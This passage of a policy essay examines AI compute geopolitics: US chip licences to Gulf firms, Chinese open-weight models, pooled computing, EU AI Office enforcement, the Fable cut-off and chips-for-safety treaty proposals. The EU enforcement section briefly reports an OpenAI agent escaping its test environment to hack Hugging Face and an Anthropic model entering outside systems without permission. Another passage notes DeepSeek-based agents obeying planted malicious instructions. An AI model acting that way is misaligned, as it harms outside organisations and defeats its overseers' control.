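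The licences that followed were smaller. In November 2025 the Commerce Department authorised G42 and Humain to buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 Blackwell chips each. With servers and cooling, 35,000 of these chips draw perhaps 70 megawatts, or 1.4% of the planned campus. Microsoft, which holds its own licences, said the same month that it had already sent the Emirates chips equivalent to 21,500 of Nvidia's older A100s (about 6,800 H100e) and had permission to send nearly three times that amount in addition. Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast* counts five gigawatts of announced projects in the Emirates and 3.5 in Saudi Arabia, and warns that multi-gigawatt projects there face higher risks of delay or failure than those in the United States or Europe.

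The United States asked for substantial commitments in return. G42 had agreed to remove Huawei equipment and had sold its Chinese investments before Microsoft invested $1.5 billion in it in 2024. Under the 2025 framework, the Emirates promised to finance data centres in the United States at least as large as those in the Emirates, and to bring their security rules closer to America's. The licences for G42 and Humain also carry security and reporting requirements. The Gulf states could accept these terms because they have cheap energy and ample capital. However, Epoch AI warned in April 2026 that a prolonged crisis in the Strait of Hormuz could disrupt Gulf investment in AI.

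Countries with less to invest can try the American AI Exports Program, which Trump ordered in July 2025. Groups of companies propose complete packages of chips, cloud services, models, security and applications. Packages that the Commerce Department selects as priorities can receive federal loans, guarantees and diplomatic support. The buyer gets a working system without having to assemble one, but American companies supply nearly every layer of it. The chips still need any legally required export licences.

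The US State Department launched Pax Silica in December 2025 as an initiative covering the whole supply chain from minerals to data centres. Japan, South Korea, Britain, Israel, Australia and Singapore were among the first to sign its declaration. The United Arab Emirates and Qatar joined in January 2026, and India in February. Members promise to make supply chains more secure and to protect sensitive technology, but the declaration isn't binding and gives no member a quota of chips. Membership evidently didn't settle American doubts about diversion, since Washington included Singapore in its new licence requirement of November 2026.

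That case is the best argument against relying on alignment with the United States, which can change the terms after a partner has paid. Supporters can reply that the partner also has leverage once American companies have invested billions of dollars in its data centres, and that no other country could sell it this many chips. This reply is persuasive for the Emirates, but much weaker for a country where American companies haven't built anything.

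### Chinese chips and Chinese models

China has few AI chips to export, because Chinese companies want all that Huawei can make. If Huawei exported a tenth of its 2026 output, the rest of the world would receive 88,000 H100 equivalents, about as much as the United States licensed for G42 alone. In 2025, Huawei reportedly offered customers in the Gulf and Thailand a few thousand older Ascend chips each.

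American pressure also deters buyers. In May 2025 the US Commerce Department warned that using Huawei's Ascend chips could violate American export law, because they probably contain American technology or were made with it. Days later, a Malaysian deputy minister announced a national AI system with 3,000 Huawei chips by 2026, but her office soon withdrew the statement. A government that depends on Nvidia for most of its compute would take a large risk by buying 3,000 slower chips.

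Renting from Chinese cloud companies is easier. Huawei opened a cloud region in Riyadh in 2023 and another in Cairo in 2024, and Alibaba has data centres in several developing countries. Customers get local servers, often in places that American companies reached later or not at all. But customers can't easily tell how many AI chips the service uses, and those chips come from the same limited supply.

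China's open-weight models have spread much further, because people can download them without a factory or a licence. In November 2025 AI Singapore, a national programme, released a version of its South-East Asian language model built on Alibaba's Qwen. Earlier versions were built on American and other models. The programme started with a capable model of 32 billion weights and paid only to adapt it.

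American companies also choose Chinese open-weight models, although they can buy any model they like. On 20 November 2026 the Republican chairs of two House committees reported that both start-ups and large companies were adopting these models because they are cheap, easy to customise and work well. The chairs named Airbnb, DoorDash and the maker of the coding tool Cursor, according to The Record's *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke from House chairmen* (2026). They called the trend a security risk, warned that removing the models later would take years, and recommended barring them from federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure. Because the chairs want to restrict the models, they had no reason to exaggerate their quality. A ministry in Nairobi would probably find the models good value too.

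There is some evidence for the security concern. In September 2025 CAISI, the US government's AI testing centre, found that agents running on DeepSeek's R1-0528 were on average twelve times as likely as agents on leading American models to obey malicious instructions planted in their work. Chinese models also tend to repeat the Chinese government's position on subjects such as Taiwan. Users can fix part of this, because they can test, filter and retrain a model they have downloaded, and Beijing can't switch it off. But they can't make Chinese companies keep publishing new models. If Alibaba or Moonshot stopped, users would still have the old models but would gradually fall behind.

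An open-weight model also removes only the cost of training. The country still needs chips to run it, and those are still mostly American.

### Sharing a machine or a laboratory

Countries that can't fill a cluster by themselves can share one. Through EuroHPC, researchers across the continent already use JUPITER in Germany, and the gigafactory scheme extends this sharing. Eighteen member states, including Estonia, Latvia and Croatia, have signed the agreement to buy computing time together, according to the Digital Skills and Jobs Platform's *EU AI Gigafactories call open until 12 November*. Sharing also keeps chips in use more of the time, because one country's researchers can use the hours that another's leave free.

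A more ambitious option is a shared laboratory. The Centre for Future Generations, a Brussels think tank, has proposed a "CERN for AI", named after the European physics laboratory, which it estimates would cost €30 to €35 billion over its first three years. The European Commission's RAISE pilot, which supports the use of AI in science, opened in November 2025 with €107 million, less than half a percent of that sum. Others want a laboratory shared by middle powers such as Canada, Britain and Japan. In January 2026 Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, urged like-minded democracies to cooperate on AI to avoid having to choose between "hegemons and hyperscalers". At that time, no group of governments had agreed to pay for a frontier laboratory.

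Members of a laboratory have to agree on much more than members of a computing pool, who can divide chip-hours by a formula. A laboratory trains one main model at a time, so its members must settle which languages the model favours, who may sell it and where the chips are located. European governments settled such questions for CERN and Airbus, which advocates cite as precedents, but this took years, and a frontier model is out of date within months. A computing pool therefore seems the better place to start.

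In Africa, a company has made more progress than governments. Cassava Technologies, founded by Zimbabwean billionaire Strive Masiyiwa, announced in 2025 that it would install 3,000 Nvidia chips in South Africa and expand to about 12,000 across South Africa, Egypt, Kenya, Morocco and Nigeria within three to four years. It estimated the cost at up to $720 million, or $60,000 per chip. At a summit in Kigali that April, African governments also proposed a $60 billion AI fund that would draw on public, private and philanthropic money, but they did not have contributions to match that target when they announced it. Universities could share a regional facility instead of each buying a few chips, but if they can't afford its prices, it will end up serving banks and telephone companies.

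A United Nations advisory body recommended in 2024 that countries create a global fund for AI and a network of centres offering training, data and compute. Secretary-General António Guterres later set a target of $3 billion, and in February 2026 was still asking governments and companies to contribute. At the costs in the budget above, $3 billion would buy and run about 36,000 Blackwell chips for five years, roughly the number the United States licensed for G42. However, the fund is also supposed to pay for skills and data. It is arguably too small to change who builds frontier models, but it is meant to provide basic capacity, and a thousand chips would make a large difference to a region that has almost none.

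### Is sovereign compute worth it for a small state?

Europe 2031 argues that foreign companies and governments will hesitate to cut off a continent's access to AI if that continent holds a meaningful share of the world's compute. This may be true of the EU, whose share Europe 2031 puts at about 5%. A small state can't acquire enough compute to have the same effect. Ten thousand Blackwell chips would be about 0.1% of the compute that vendors had sold by the end of 2025, which is too little to change policy in Washington or Beijing.

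The better argument for a small state to have its own chips is continuity. Chips in the country keep running if a foreign provider withdraws its model or a government orders it to, as happened when Washington blocked access to Anthropic's Fable. A hospital could move to an open-weight model on domestic machines within days if someone had prepared for the switch. Domestic machines can also process records that cannot legally leave the country, and they give local engineers practice in running large systems. None of this requires the best chips or very many of them.

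However, owning a cluster is expensive for what it provides. The cluster in the budget would cost a country of five million people about €30 per person a year, and its owner would have to replace the chips after about five years, which would require the US government's permission. The same money would buy access to better models today if spent on contracts with several foreign providers. Teachers, datasets and reliable electricity might also increase the use of AI more than chips would. India's experience suggests that people may not use the chips even at a third of the usual price.

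How much computing power a country should buy therefore depends on what it could not do without. For continuity, a tenth of the cluster, or a thousand chips, is probably enough. That would cost about €15 million a year, or €3 per person, and by the calculation above could handle some 200 million questions a day. The state could rent any further capacity or take a share in a regional machine, and buy more chips once its own were busy. Building a frontier model alone is much harder to justify, because the state would use most of a large cluster's time to produce a model slightly worse than those others release for free.

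## Can a country govern AI without chips of its own?

A country that decides not to buy a large cluster of AI chips may still want to influence how others build and sell AI. To do so, it needs legal authority over at least some of those developers or sellers, information about their systems, people who can test them, and a penalty that developers would find worse than complying. Having chips at home helps with some of these needs, but less than one might expect.

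### What chips at home add

Oxford researchers counted the world's AI cloud regions to find out which governments could regulate AI through them. A government has authority over data centers on its territory, so a country that hosts training-grade chips could set conditions while a developer is still making a model. A country that hosts inference chips could set conditions when somebody runs a model.

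But governments also have authority over companies headquartered in their country and companies that sell to its residents. In June 2026, the US government ordered Anthropic, an American company, to cut foreigners off from its best models. It could presumably have done the same if the chips running those models had been in Norway.

Chips at home are more useful as a source of information, since an inspector who counts them can work out the largest training run that someone could hide at a site. But to find out whether a model would help somebody build a weapon, a government needs the developer's documents, a whistleblower or its own tests.

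Testing takes surprisingly little compute. A closed model runs on the developer's chips while the tester sends it questions over the internet. An open-weight model needs hardware, but not much. Suppose a regulator sets 10,000 long tasks for a model with 48 billion active weights, and each task takes a million tokens at about 10^11 FLOP per token:

10^4 × 10^6 × 10^11 = 10^21 FLOP

Testing a model with as many active weights as Meituan's LongCat 2.0 would take about one ten-thousandth of the computing power Meituan used to train it. Running at 10% of their peak speed, 100 rented H100s would finish the tests in 28 hours and cost about $16,000 at the rental price Sastry and colleagues give. Finding people who can design the tasks and interpret the results is much harder.

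A government that hosts a data centre can shut it down, while one with a large market can fine a company or ban its product. How well a fine works depends on the size of the market. For example, a developer with worldwide sales of €40 billion might face a fine of 3% of those sales, or €1.2 billion. If it earns €10 billion a year in the EU, it will pay the fine and stay. If it earns €40 million a year in a small country that copies the EU's law, the fine equals thirty years of local sales, and it will leave.

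Few governments have everything they need.

| Place | What it can use | What it mostly lacks |
|---|---|---|
| European Union | A large market and a law with heavy fines | Technical staff, and a view of unreleased models |
| Netherlands, Taiwan, South Korea, Japan | Machines, chips, memory or materials that others need | Freedom to use them without regard to Washington |
| Malaysia and the Gulf states | Land, electricity and, in the Gulf, capital | Control over what tenants run |
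| United Kingdom | Skilled testers | A legal right to test |
| A low-income country | Law over local sellers, and other countries' test results | Market size and staff |

### The European Union

American companies make most of the models that the EU's AI Act is aimed at, and the EU regulates them as sellers in its market. A company that offers a general-purpose model there must document it. Makers of the most capable models must also assess and reduce "systemic" risks such as cyberattacks and loss of control.

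The European Commission's AI Office has been able to enforce these duties since 2 August 2026. Christoph (2026), in *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*, describes how its powers escalate. The office can first demand documents. If those aren't enough, it can evaluate the model, with access to source code if necessary. It can then require the developer to reduce a risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. The maximum fine is 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Ignoring a request for information or refusing access can cost 1% or €7.5 million.

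So far the AI Office has asked companies for information. It sent its first formal requests on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* reports that the Commission asked about cybersecurity, safety and copyright. Over the summer an OpenAI agent had escaped its test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models, and an Anthropic model had entered three outside organisations' systems without permission. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026) reports that the office judged that the documents the two companies had volunteered were insufficient.

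*The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that by late November the Commission had gone back for more detail, asking how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU and what the companies had changed. The Commission had announced no fine or recall under these powers, though a spokesman had said in September that in extreme cases it could "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models" (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*).

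A fine could take years. The Commission opened a case against X under its law on online platforms in December 2023 and fined the company two years later. At that pace, a case opened now would end in late 2028, when the model would be several generations old. A recall could come sooner, but Europeans would then lose the model, just as they did when Washington cut them off. The threat of a recall is more believable if they have another model to use. European chips running open-weight models would therefore give the AI Office a little more power, even though the office wouldn't use the chips itself.

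There may also be a legal gap, because the Act's duties mainly concern models that a company puts on the European market. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) raises the question of whether those duties cover a model that escapes during testing. If they don't, the EU has no clear authority over some of the systems that worry it most, which are in American data centres and not yet for sale.

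The office also can't easily check what developers tell it. In an open letter that Uuk summarises, three civil-society groups point out that the strictest duties depend on companies' own declarations, including how much compute they used. The compute figure helps determine which models get extra scrutiny, although efficiency gains are making it a weaker test. Most of the machines that could confirm the figure are in the United States.

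### Too few people

Soares (2026), in *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*, reports that the AI Office has 145 staff, of whom 34 work on regulation and compliance and 38 on AI safety. The Commission has asked for 38 more. Politis, in *EU Begins Enforcing New AI Act Rules as Commission Expands Staffing*, expects about 40 new posts in those two units during 2027 and says a panel of 60 independent experts will help. Even with those posts, the two units would have only about 110 people. Christoph reports that Pour Demain, one of the groups behind the open letter, has called for at least 160 by 2030 to supervise general-purpose models alone.

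National authorities, which must enforce much of the rest of the Act, are further behind. By March 2026, seven months after the deadline, only eight of the 27 member states had told the Commission who their point of contact was, according to a European Parliament briefing reported by the Chinese business newspaper Yicai.

Britain has skilled testers, but they depend on AI companies for access to models. The country's AI Security Institute, founded in 2023, had more than 100 technical staff by 2025 and advertised salaries of up to £145,000. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the institute was one of the bodies that spent thousands of hours attacking the safeguards of Anthropic's Fable 5 before its release. But a developer that dislikes the institute's findings can release the model anyway, or keep the testers out next time.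 The institute's influence comes from being good at the work, since it finds flaws that companies would rather fix before launch.

The EU's AI Office can compel access to AI models but has few people to use it. If Britain and the EU combined that power with Britain's staff, they would have a strong regulator. The two already belong to the same international network of government testing bodies, along with the United States, Japan and South Korea.

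### Countries that make part of the chip

In September 2025, Taiwan used its chip exports to put pressure on South Africa, which wanted to downgrade Taiwan's office in Pretoria. Taiwan announced that it would restrict exports of chips and related products to South Africa, but suspended the plan two days later, when South Africa offered talks.

Japan had less success in 2019 when, during a dispute over wartime forced labour, it tightened export controls on three chemicals that South Korean chip and display makers needed. The Korean companies found other suppliers and their government paid for domestic production, so by the time Japan lifted the last of the controls in 2023, its companies had lost some of the market. Such a threat works best when the other side has no time to adapt. ASML's machines and TSMC's factories would take far longer to replace than a chemical, so the Netherlands and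 Taiwan have more leverage.

But they share that power with the United States, whose export rules cover many of their products, and Taiwan also depends on American arms. A Dutch minister who blocked sales of machines to an American chipmaker until AI companies accepted safety rules would provoke a dispute with the country's main ally and cost ASML sales. No government in this position is known to have tried this. Their existing export controls serve security and diplomatic aims.

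These countries regulate AI itself through ordinary law, often lightly. South Korea's AI Basic Act, in force since January 2026, requires large foreign AI companies to appoint a local representative. The maximum fine is 30 million won, about $20,000, which is less than the launch price of one H100. Japan's 2025 AI law has no penalties. South Korea could hurt an American AI company far more by delaying shipments of memory chips than by fining it, but a delay would also hurt the Korean suppliers, SK Hynix and Samsung.

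### Countries that host the data centres

Malaysia decides who may build on its land and draw from its grid. In 2024 the state of Johor turned down almost 30% of applications for data centres, partly to save water and electricity. These powers let Malaysia limit how much AI infrastructure gets built there, but give it little control over how anyone uses it. An official who thinks that a tenant is training a dangerous model can't see what the tenant's machines are running. The official can cut off the whole building, but that would also cut off every hospital and bank that uses it.

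The Gulf states have more to bargain with because they also supply money. MGX, an Abu Dhabi fund, invested in OpenAI in 2024. A minority investor gets a share of the profits and may be consulted, but it can't veto what a model is allowed to do. A Saudi draft law of 2025 would even give up some of the kingdom's authority by letting foreign governments run data centres there under their own laws. It is meant to attract customers who don't want a Saudi court deciding about their data. Saudi Arabia would then have less control over chips on its own soil than the EU has over a chatbot in California.

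### Countries with neither chips nor a large market

Nigeria, which has very few AI chips, fined Meta $220 million in 2024 over its handling of WhatsApp users' data. Meta told a court that it might have to shut down Facebook and Instagram in the country, but it kept them running after a tribunal upheld the fine in April 2025. Nigeria has more than 200 million people. Malawi has about a tenth as many, and they are poorer, so the same threat would be more credible there.

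A government like Malawi's can still forbid a bank from using a model that discriminates, or a school from using one that doesn't work in Chichewa, because it regulates banks and schools directly. It can get information cheaply from other countries' tests. Christoph suggests that if EU enforcement produces useful findings, regulators elsewhere can build on them. Small countries could also adopt a common rule and enforce it together, so that a developer who refused to comply would lose access to the whole region's market.

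Such a country can't influence how developers build the model, however. It depends on international rules for that, and it seldom takpart in negotiating them. The UN advisory body that proposed a global AI fund also looked at seven international AI governance initiatives outside the UN. Only the seven G7 countries had taken part in all of them, and 118 countries had taken part in none.

Diplomatic alliances and having officials to spare probably explain the pattern better than computing power does. Italy and Canada were in all seven with small shares of the world's chips, and Kenya, with hardly any, was a founding member of the network of testing bodies. The UN is more open, and in February 2026 its General Assembly appointed a 40-member scientific panel on AI by 117 votes to 2. But the United States voted against, and any limits on frontier AI that it rejected would leave out most frontier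 developers. According to a Financial Times report that Uuk summarises, the EU is now pursuing a global pact through the G7, the G20 and the UN, in the hope that the Democrats' victory in the midterm elections will make the US government more willing to agree.

### When a supplier cuts off access

On 12 June 2026, the US government ordered Anthropic to suspend access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for all foreign nationals, including those it employed. To be sure of complying, Anthropic switched both models off for everyone. It understood that the government was worried about a way to bypass Fable's safeguards, but it considered the bypass minor. Bloomberg called the order unprecedented (*Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order*, 2026). The US government lifted it 18 days later (Miller, *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*, 2026).

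The cut-off also affected regulators. *Early users of Anthropic’s Mythos still have access after US order* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, lost access, while some companies that had been testing a preview of Mythos, including Cisco, kept it. Even if the AI Office's right to demand access had already been in force, it might not have helped in those weeks, because a company can't easily obey both a European order to open a model to European officials and an American order to keep foreigners out.

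Reiners (2026), in *Washington Could Defuse Europe's “Kill Switch” Fears*, thinks that Europeans overreacted. Reiners sees the order as a hasty response to a security scare and argues that a government that wanted to coerce its allies would have better methods than shutting down its most profitable companies. That is persuasive about June, when American customers lost the models too, but it may be less true next time. The law firm Greenberg Traurig, in *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, advises developers to consider whether they need controls based on users' nationality. Once developers have such controls, the government can cut off one country without affecting users elsewhere, so carrying out the threat would do less harm to the United States.

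Cloud services are nearly as easy to withdraw as models. In July 2025 Microsoft suspended services to Nayara Energy, an Indian oil refiner part-owned by Russia's Rosneft, after the EU imposed sanctions on Nayara. Microsoft restored them within about a week, after Nayara went to court in Delhi. Neither Microsoft nor the servers were European, but the EU sanctions still disrupted the refiner's services because Microsoft has a great deal to lose in Europe.

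A ban on new chips takes the longest to have an effect, because the old ones keep running. The EU has tried to get some protection. It joined the American-led Pax Silica group in June 2026 with informal assurances that it wouldn't have to copy American chip controls, for example on ASML's machines. Reiners writes that the EU's chief negotiator's main request was guaranteed access to chips and models, but he didn't get it.

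### Does the threat stop governments from regulating?

In August 2025, President Trump threatened tariffs and limits on chip exports against countries whose digital taxes or rules hurt American technology companies. Two months earlier he had broken off trade talks with Canada over its digital services tax, and Canada dropped the tax within two days. That is the clearest case of a government giving way, and it did so because it feared losing trade. In December 2025 the United States also barred Thierry Breton, a former European commissioner who had championed the EU's platform law, from entering the country.

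The EU has been harder to pressure. When it announced an €890 million fine for Google in July 2026, Trump warned of "a very big price", according to Soares. The AI Office still sent its first requests a month later. The EU has postponed the Act's rules for high-risk uses of AI to December 2027, or August 2028 for AI inside regulated products. It is hard to say how much American pressure contributed, because many European companies had asked for a delay and the technical standards were late. Pressure may also deter laws without leaving a record, for example if a small country never drafts one because its trade ministry is nervous.

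### Do only countries with compute have a say?

A country does not need a large share of the world's chips to govern AI that companies sell. The EU has a small share, but it can demand documents, order changes and take a product off the market. Malaysia has a great many chips but can't do any of this as effectively to a foreign developer. Where a company has its headquarters and where it makes its money both seem to matter more than where its machines are.

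People who stress compute are closer to the truth about AI that a developer keeps to itself. A model that runs only inside an American company's data centre has no European customers, so the EU has no sale to forbid and can only put pressure on the company through its other products. The United States has the company, the site and most of the chips. Taiwan or the Netherlands could slow the supply of new hardware, but neither could stop a training run that had already begun. If developers start holding their best models back for months and using them mainly for their own research, the EU's market will give it less power over the systems that matter most. Gigafactories in Europe won't restore that power unless those developers choose to train there.

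## Could access to chips be traded for international safety commitments?

The European Union has little power over a model that an American company never puts on sale, but the company can't keep training such models without new chips. The few governments that control the supply of advanced chips could make safety rules a condition of sale, and states that refused would fall behind. So far the United States has used its control of chips to obtain safeguards against smuggling, investment in American data centres and a share of Nvidia's revenue from China. No government is known to have offered chips in return for rules on how safely other countries develop AI.

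### Five versions of the bargain

The fullest accounts of the idea are *Chips for Peace* (O'Keefe, 2024) and *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2025). The table compares their main proposals with three alternatives.

| Version | What the suppliers give | What the others give | Who decides | If somebody cheats |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chips for Peace | Chips, cloud computing and a share of AI's benefits | Common safety rules at home, and a promise not to supply outsiders | Members negotiate standards and write them into national law | Expulsion, with loss of chips and models |
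| American licences | Chips for a named company | Security measures and reports | The US Commerce Department | No further licences |
| Secure Chips Agreement | Large numbers of the newest chips | AI regulation that passes inspection | An international agency certifies, and exporting states enforce | No more chips until the country complies |
| Joint laboratory | A share in one frontier project | Money, and no rival project | The members, probably led by the United States | Loss of a place in the project |
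| US–China cap | Limits on their own training runs | The same limits | Both governments, with a technical body | Sanctions, loss of reputation or the end of the cap |

Under Chips for Peace, members would hold their frontier developers to a common standard covering only catastrophic risks. The countries that gained most from AI would share the gains, especially with poorer members. All members would keep dangerous models and the hardware for building them from non-members. Sharing the gains would compensate members for the cost of regulation, and the ban on supplying non-members would stop a country with lax rules from undercutting everyone else. O'Keefe, who had previously worked at OpenAI, doubts that states would let an international body regulate their AI companies directly. National regulators would therefore do most of the regulating, while the organisation's experts and other members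 checked on the regulators.

The shared benefits could be cheap access to models, help in adapting them, reserved computing time or cash. O'Keefe warns that a state might take shared chips and model weights and then leave. A supplier can avoid this by sharing only what it can switch off, such as access to a model run in American data centres. But the recipient would then depend on the supplier's goodwill, a dependence that alarmed Europeans when Washington cut off Fable. Chips are a compromise because a state that leaves can keep using them, but they soon become outdated.

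US chip licences for the Gulf companies G42 and Humain already carry security and reporting conditions that Washington sets alone. Belfield's Secure Chips Agreement would apply conditions to whole countries, and an International AI Agency would judge whether they had met them. Exporting states would first register every advanced chip, which Belfield thinks would initially require reports from only six companies. They would then audit the chain of owners and add security features to the chips. They would refuse chips to a country because of inadequate AI regulation only in the last phase. Belfield expects the agency to start without China. If it does, China could get chips only by meeting standards it had not helped write.

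*Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)* (2023) goes much further, proposing a single secure laboratory and a worldwide ban on large training runs elsewhere. In *Taking control* (2023), the laboratory would also distribute the benefits of safe systems and stop others from developing advanced AI illegally. Belfield prefers a partnership between the United States, its allies and their companies, modelled on the F-35 fighter programme, in which a partner's contribution affects how much technology it gets and how soon it receives aircraft. The programme also provides a precedent for punishing a partner. In 2019 the United States removed Turkey for buying a Russian air-defence system, although Turkey said it had already paid $1.4 billion towards the F-35 programme.

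Belfield ranks the partnership ahead of a private or a national project on five of seven criteria, including safety and legitimacy, but last on feasibility. Cost is one obstacle. To hold half of the 20 million H100e that vendors had sold by the end of 2025, a laboratory would need 4 million Blackwell chips, which would cost €200 billion at the price implied by the EU's gigafactory plans. Enlisting the companies that already own the chips, as Belfield suggests, would be cheaper, but they would have to stop competing with one another.

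The United States and China could agree to cap training compute without either selling chips to the other, though each would want proof that the other had stayed below the limit. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) compares eight proposals for international agreements, four of which specify limits. The lowest outright ban starts at 10^24 FLOP, in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), and the highest at 10^27. The level of the cap largely determines which country it restricts more. Training Meituan's LongCat 2.0 took ten times the lower figure, so a cap at that level would stop frontier training in both countries. A cap of 10^27 would allow a run forty times the size of Kimi K3's, so Chinese developers would have room to grow, and American ones would probably reach the limit first.

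The 2025 draft would also monitor training runs above 10^22 FLOP and regulate any cluster larger than 16 H100s. Sixteen H100s cost about $540,000 at their launch price, which many universities can afford. The draft would therefore cover much smaller computing facilities than the industrial-scale ones that Sastry and colleagues recommend controlling.

Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, considers why members would comply with such a pact if the NATO countries and China signed it and neither side could switch off the other's chips. Other members could impose sanctions on a violator or complain to the UN Security Council, where the United States and China both have a veto. Members would comply mainly to protect their reputations. Finke would let a member withdraw in extraordinary circumstances after four months' notice, because the fastest frontier data centre took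 about four months to build. A member that saw an outsider start building could then be free of the cap by the time the outsider finished. Finke also notes that better data and algorithms would keep improving models below the cap. The regime in *The Closing Window* (2026) therefore also limits research that would make the cap useless.

China might also obtain a cap without offering much in return. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) describes a scenario in which the United States has about 80% of the world's AI chips and a system that can do almost all remote work, and China threatens war. China's military power lets it set most of the terms despite having fewer chips. The United States agrees to slow down and let China verify that it has done so, and China might even receive the previous generation of models or a share of the economic gains.

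### What the nuclear precedent supports

In his Atoms for Peace speech of December 1953, President Eisenhower proposed sharing civilian nuclear technology while guarding against its military use. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) was founded in 1957 both to promote nuclear energy and to inspect it. Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, most countries gave up the option of nuclear weapons, and the five recognised nuclear powers promised to negotiate disarmament. Members also agreed to supply non-nuclear states with nuclear material and equipment only if the IAEA could inspect their use. O'Keefe and Belfield borrow this conditional supply, the IAEA's dual role and its checks on national authorities.

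The nuclear precedent is encouraging in some respects. President Kennedy feared in 1963 that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons by the 1970s, and nine have them today. Supplying nuclear technology on conditions helped limit the spread, though American promises to defend countries such as West Germany and Japan probably helped as much. But the IAEA grew slowly, and its model agreement on inspections dates from the early 1970s, more than a decade after its founding. At that pace, an AI agency founded in 2027 would have its inspection rules in about 2040.

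Trading chips for safety commitments would probably run into some of the same failures as nuclear non-proliferation. India promised to use a Canadian reactor and American heavy water peacefully, then used them to make the plutonium for its 1974 explosion. A country could likewise import chips for its hospitals and switch them to training a prohibited model in a day. Iraq ran a secret weapons programme in the 1980s while inspectors visited the sites it had declared. North Korea joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1985, announced its withdrawal in 2003 and tested a bomb in 2006. Finke notes that the United Nations doesn't recognise the withdrawal as legitimate, but North Korea still has nuclear weapons. In 2008 the nuclear supplier countries, urged by the United States, exempted India from their rules even though India had never signed the treaty. A valuable American partner could hope for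 a similar exemption from chip rules.

In some ways chips are easier to control than fissile material. Each item on the nuclear suppliers' dual-use list has between 6 and 59 manufacturers, by the count Belfield cites, while many steps in chipmaking have one to three. Plutonium stays usable for thousands of years, whereas an AI chip loses most of its value within about five to eight years. North Korea had to obtain its material only once, but a state cut off from new chips would fall further behind with each generation.

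But the IAEA can treat 8 kilograms of plutonium as roughly enough for one bomb, and that figure is fairly stable because it depends on physics. No amount of compute corresponds to a fixed level of danger, because better algorithms keep lowering the FLOP needed for a given capability. People can also copy a trained model, so one successful violation could supply everybody with it. O'Keefe concedes that AI chips have far more harmless uses than highly enriched uranium. A country without bomb-grade uranium can still run its hospitals and banks much as before, while a country without AI chips may miss out on a technology that every other economy is using.

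### When would a state join?

A state has reason to join if

value of access − cost of compliance > value of its best alternative

The following example is an illustration with invented numbers. Suppose the suppliers offer a country 400,000 H100e, which would be worth $10 billion a year to its economy. The first chips go to the most useful jobs, so a quarter of the chips would provide half of the value:

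value in $ billions a year = 10 × √(chips ÷ 400,000)

Compliance costs a member country $3 billion a year, including inspections and the projects it has to give up. Members must also refuse chips from smugglers and rival suppliers, much as G42 had to remove its Huawei equipment. Members can keep chips they make themselves.

| The country's alternative | Value if it joins | Cost of compliance | Value if it stays out | Gain from joining |
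|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4,000 smuggled chips | 10 | 3 | 1 | 6 |
| 100,000 chips from a rival supplier | 10 | 3 | 5 | 2 |
| 225,000 chips from a rival supplier | 10 | 3 | 7.5 | −0.5 |
| 225,000 chips made at home | 12.5 | 3 | 7.5 | 2 |
| 225,000 chips made at home, with costlier compliance | 12.5 | 6 | 7.5 | −1 |

The rival supplier can break the bargain by offering far fewer chips than the agreement does. In this example it needs 196,000, just under half as many. Chips made at home weaken the bargain less, because the country can have them and still receive the imports. They matter more when the country has more to lose by complying, for instance because the agreement would let foreigners inspect its military computers.

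Doubt about the supplier has a similar effect. If the country sees a 20% chance that Washington will take the payment and then stop supplying chips, access is worth $8 billion instead of $10 billion. After compliance costs, that leaves $5 billion, no more than the country would get from a rival's 100,000 chips.

Most countries are now near the top of the table, because Huawei has few chips to spare for them. Chinese open-weight models are a better alternative for a country that mainly wants to use AI, though it still needs chips to run them. China is closer to the bottom row, because it makes a large share of its own chips and would lose more from foreign inspection than almost any other country. The offer therefore appeals least to China, whose participation matters most after America's.

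### Would the suppliers really withhold chips?

The closest thing to a test of this trade is the AI Diffusion Rule, which would have capped most countries' chip purchases but let companies buy more if they met security conditions. By 8 May 2025, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2025), the Trump administration had signalled it would replace the rule with something simpler. It abandoned the rule on 13 May.

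One explanation is that a new president had inherited the rule from an opponent. But the rule also gave many governments and companies a reason to lobby against it at the same time. That same month, the Emirates reached their preliminary agreement to import up to 500,000 chips a year. At €50,000 per chip, including servers and buildings, that would mean spending up to €25 billion a year, much of it on American products. A government that threatens to withhold chips from such a customer has to be willing to lose those sales.

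A threat to withhold chips costs less to carry out when chips are scarce. As long as Nvidia can sell every chip it makes, one that it is not allowed to ship to Malaysia goes to another buyer, whereas in a glut the sale would be lost. The November 2026 rule, which came during a shortage, is evidence that Washington will accept disruption to billions of dollars of business when it is worried about China. It is much less certain that Washington would do so to make Brazil test its AI models, particularly since Trump revoked America's own reporting requirement for large training runs.

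The Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan would have to cooperate as well, or at least not undermine the terms. American law already covers many of their products, so Washington could refuse chips to a country without asking these governments, but it would find it harder to promise a steady supply on their behalf.

### Where diplomacy stands

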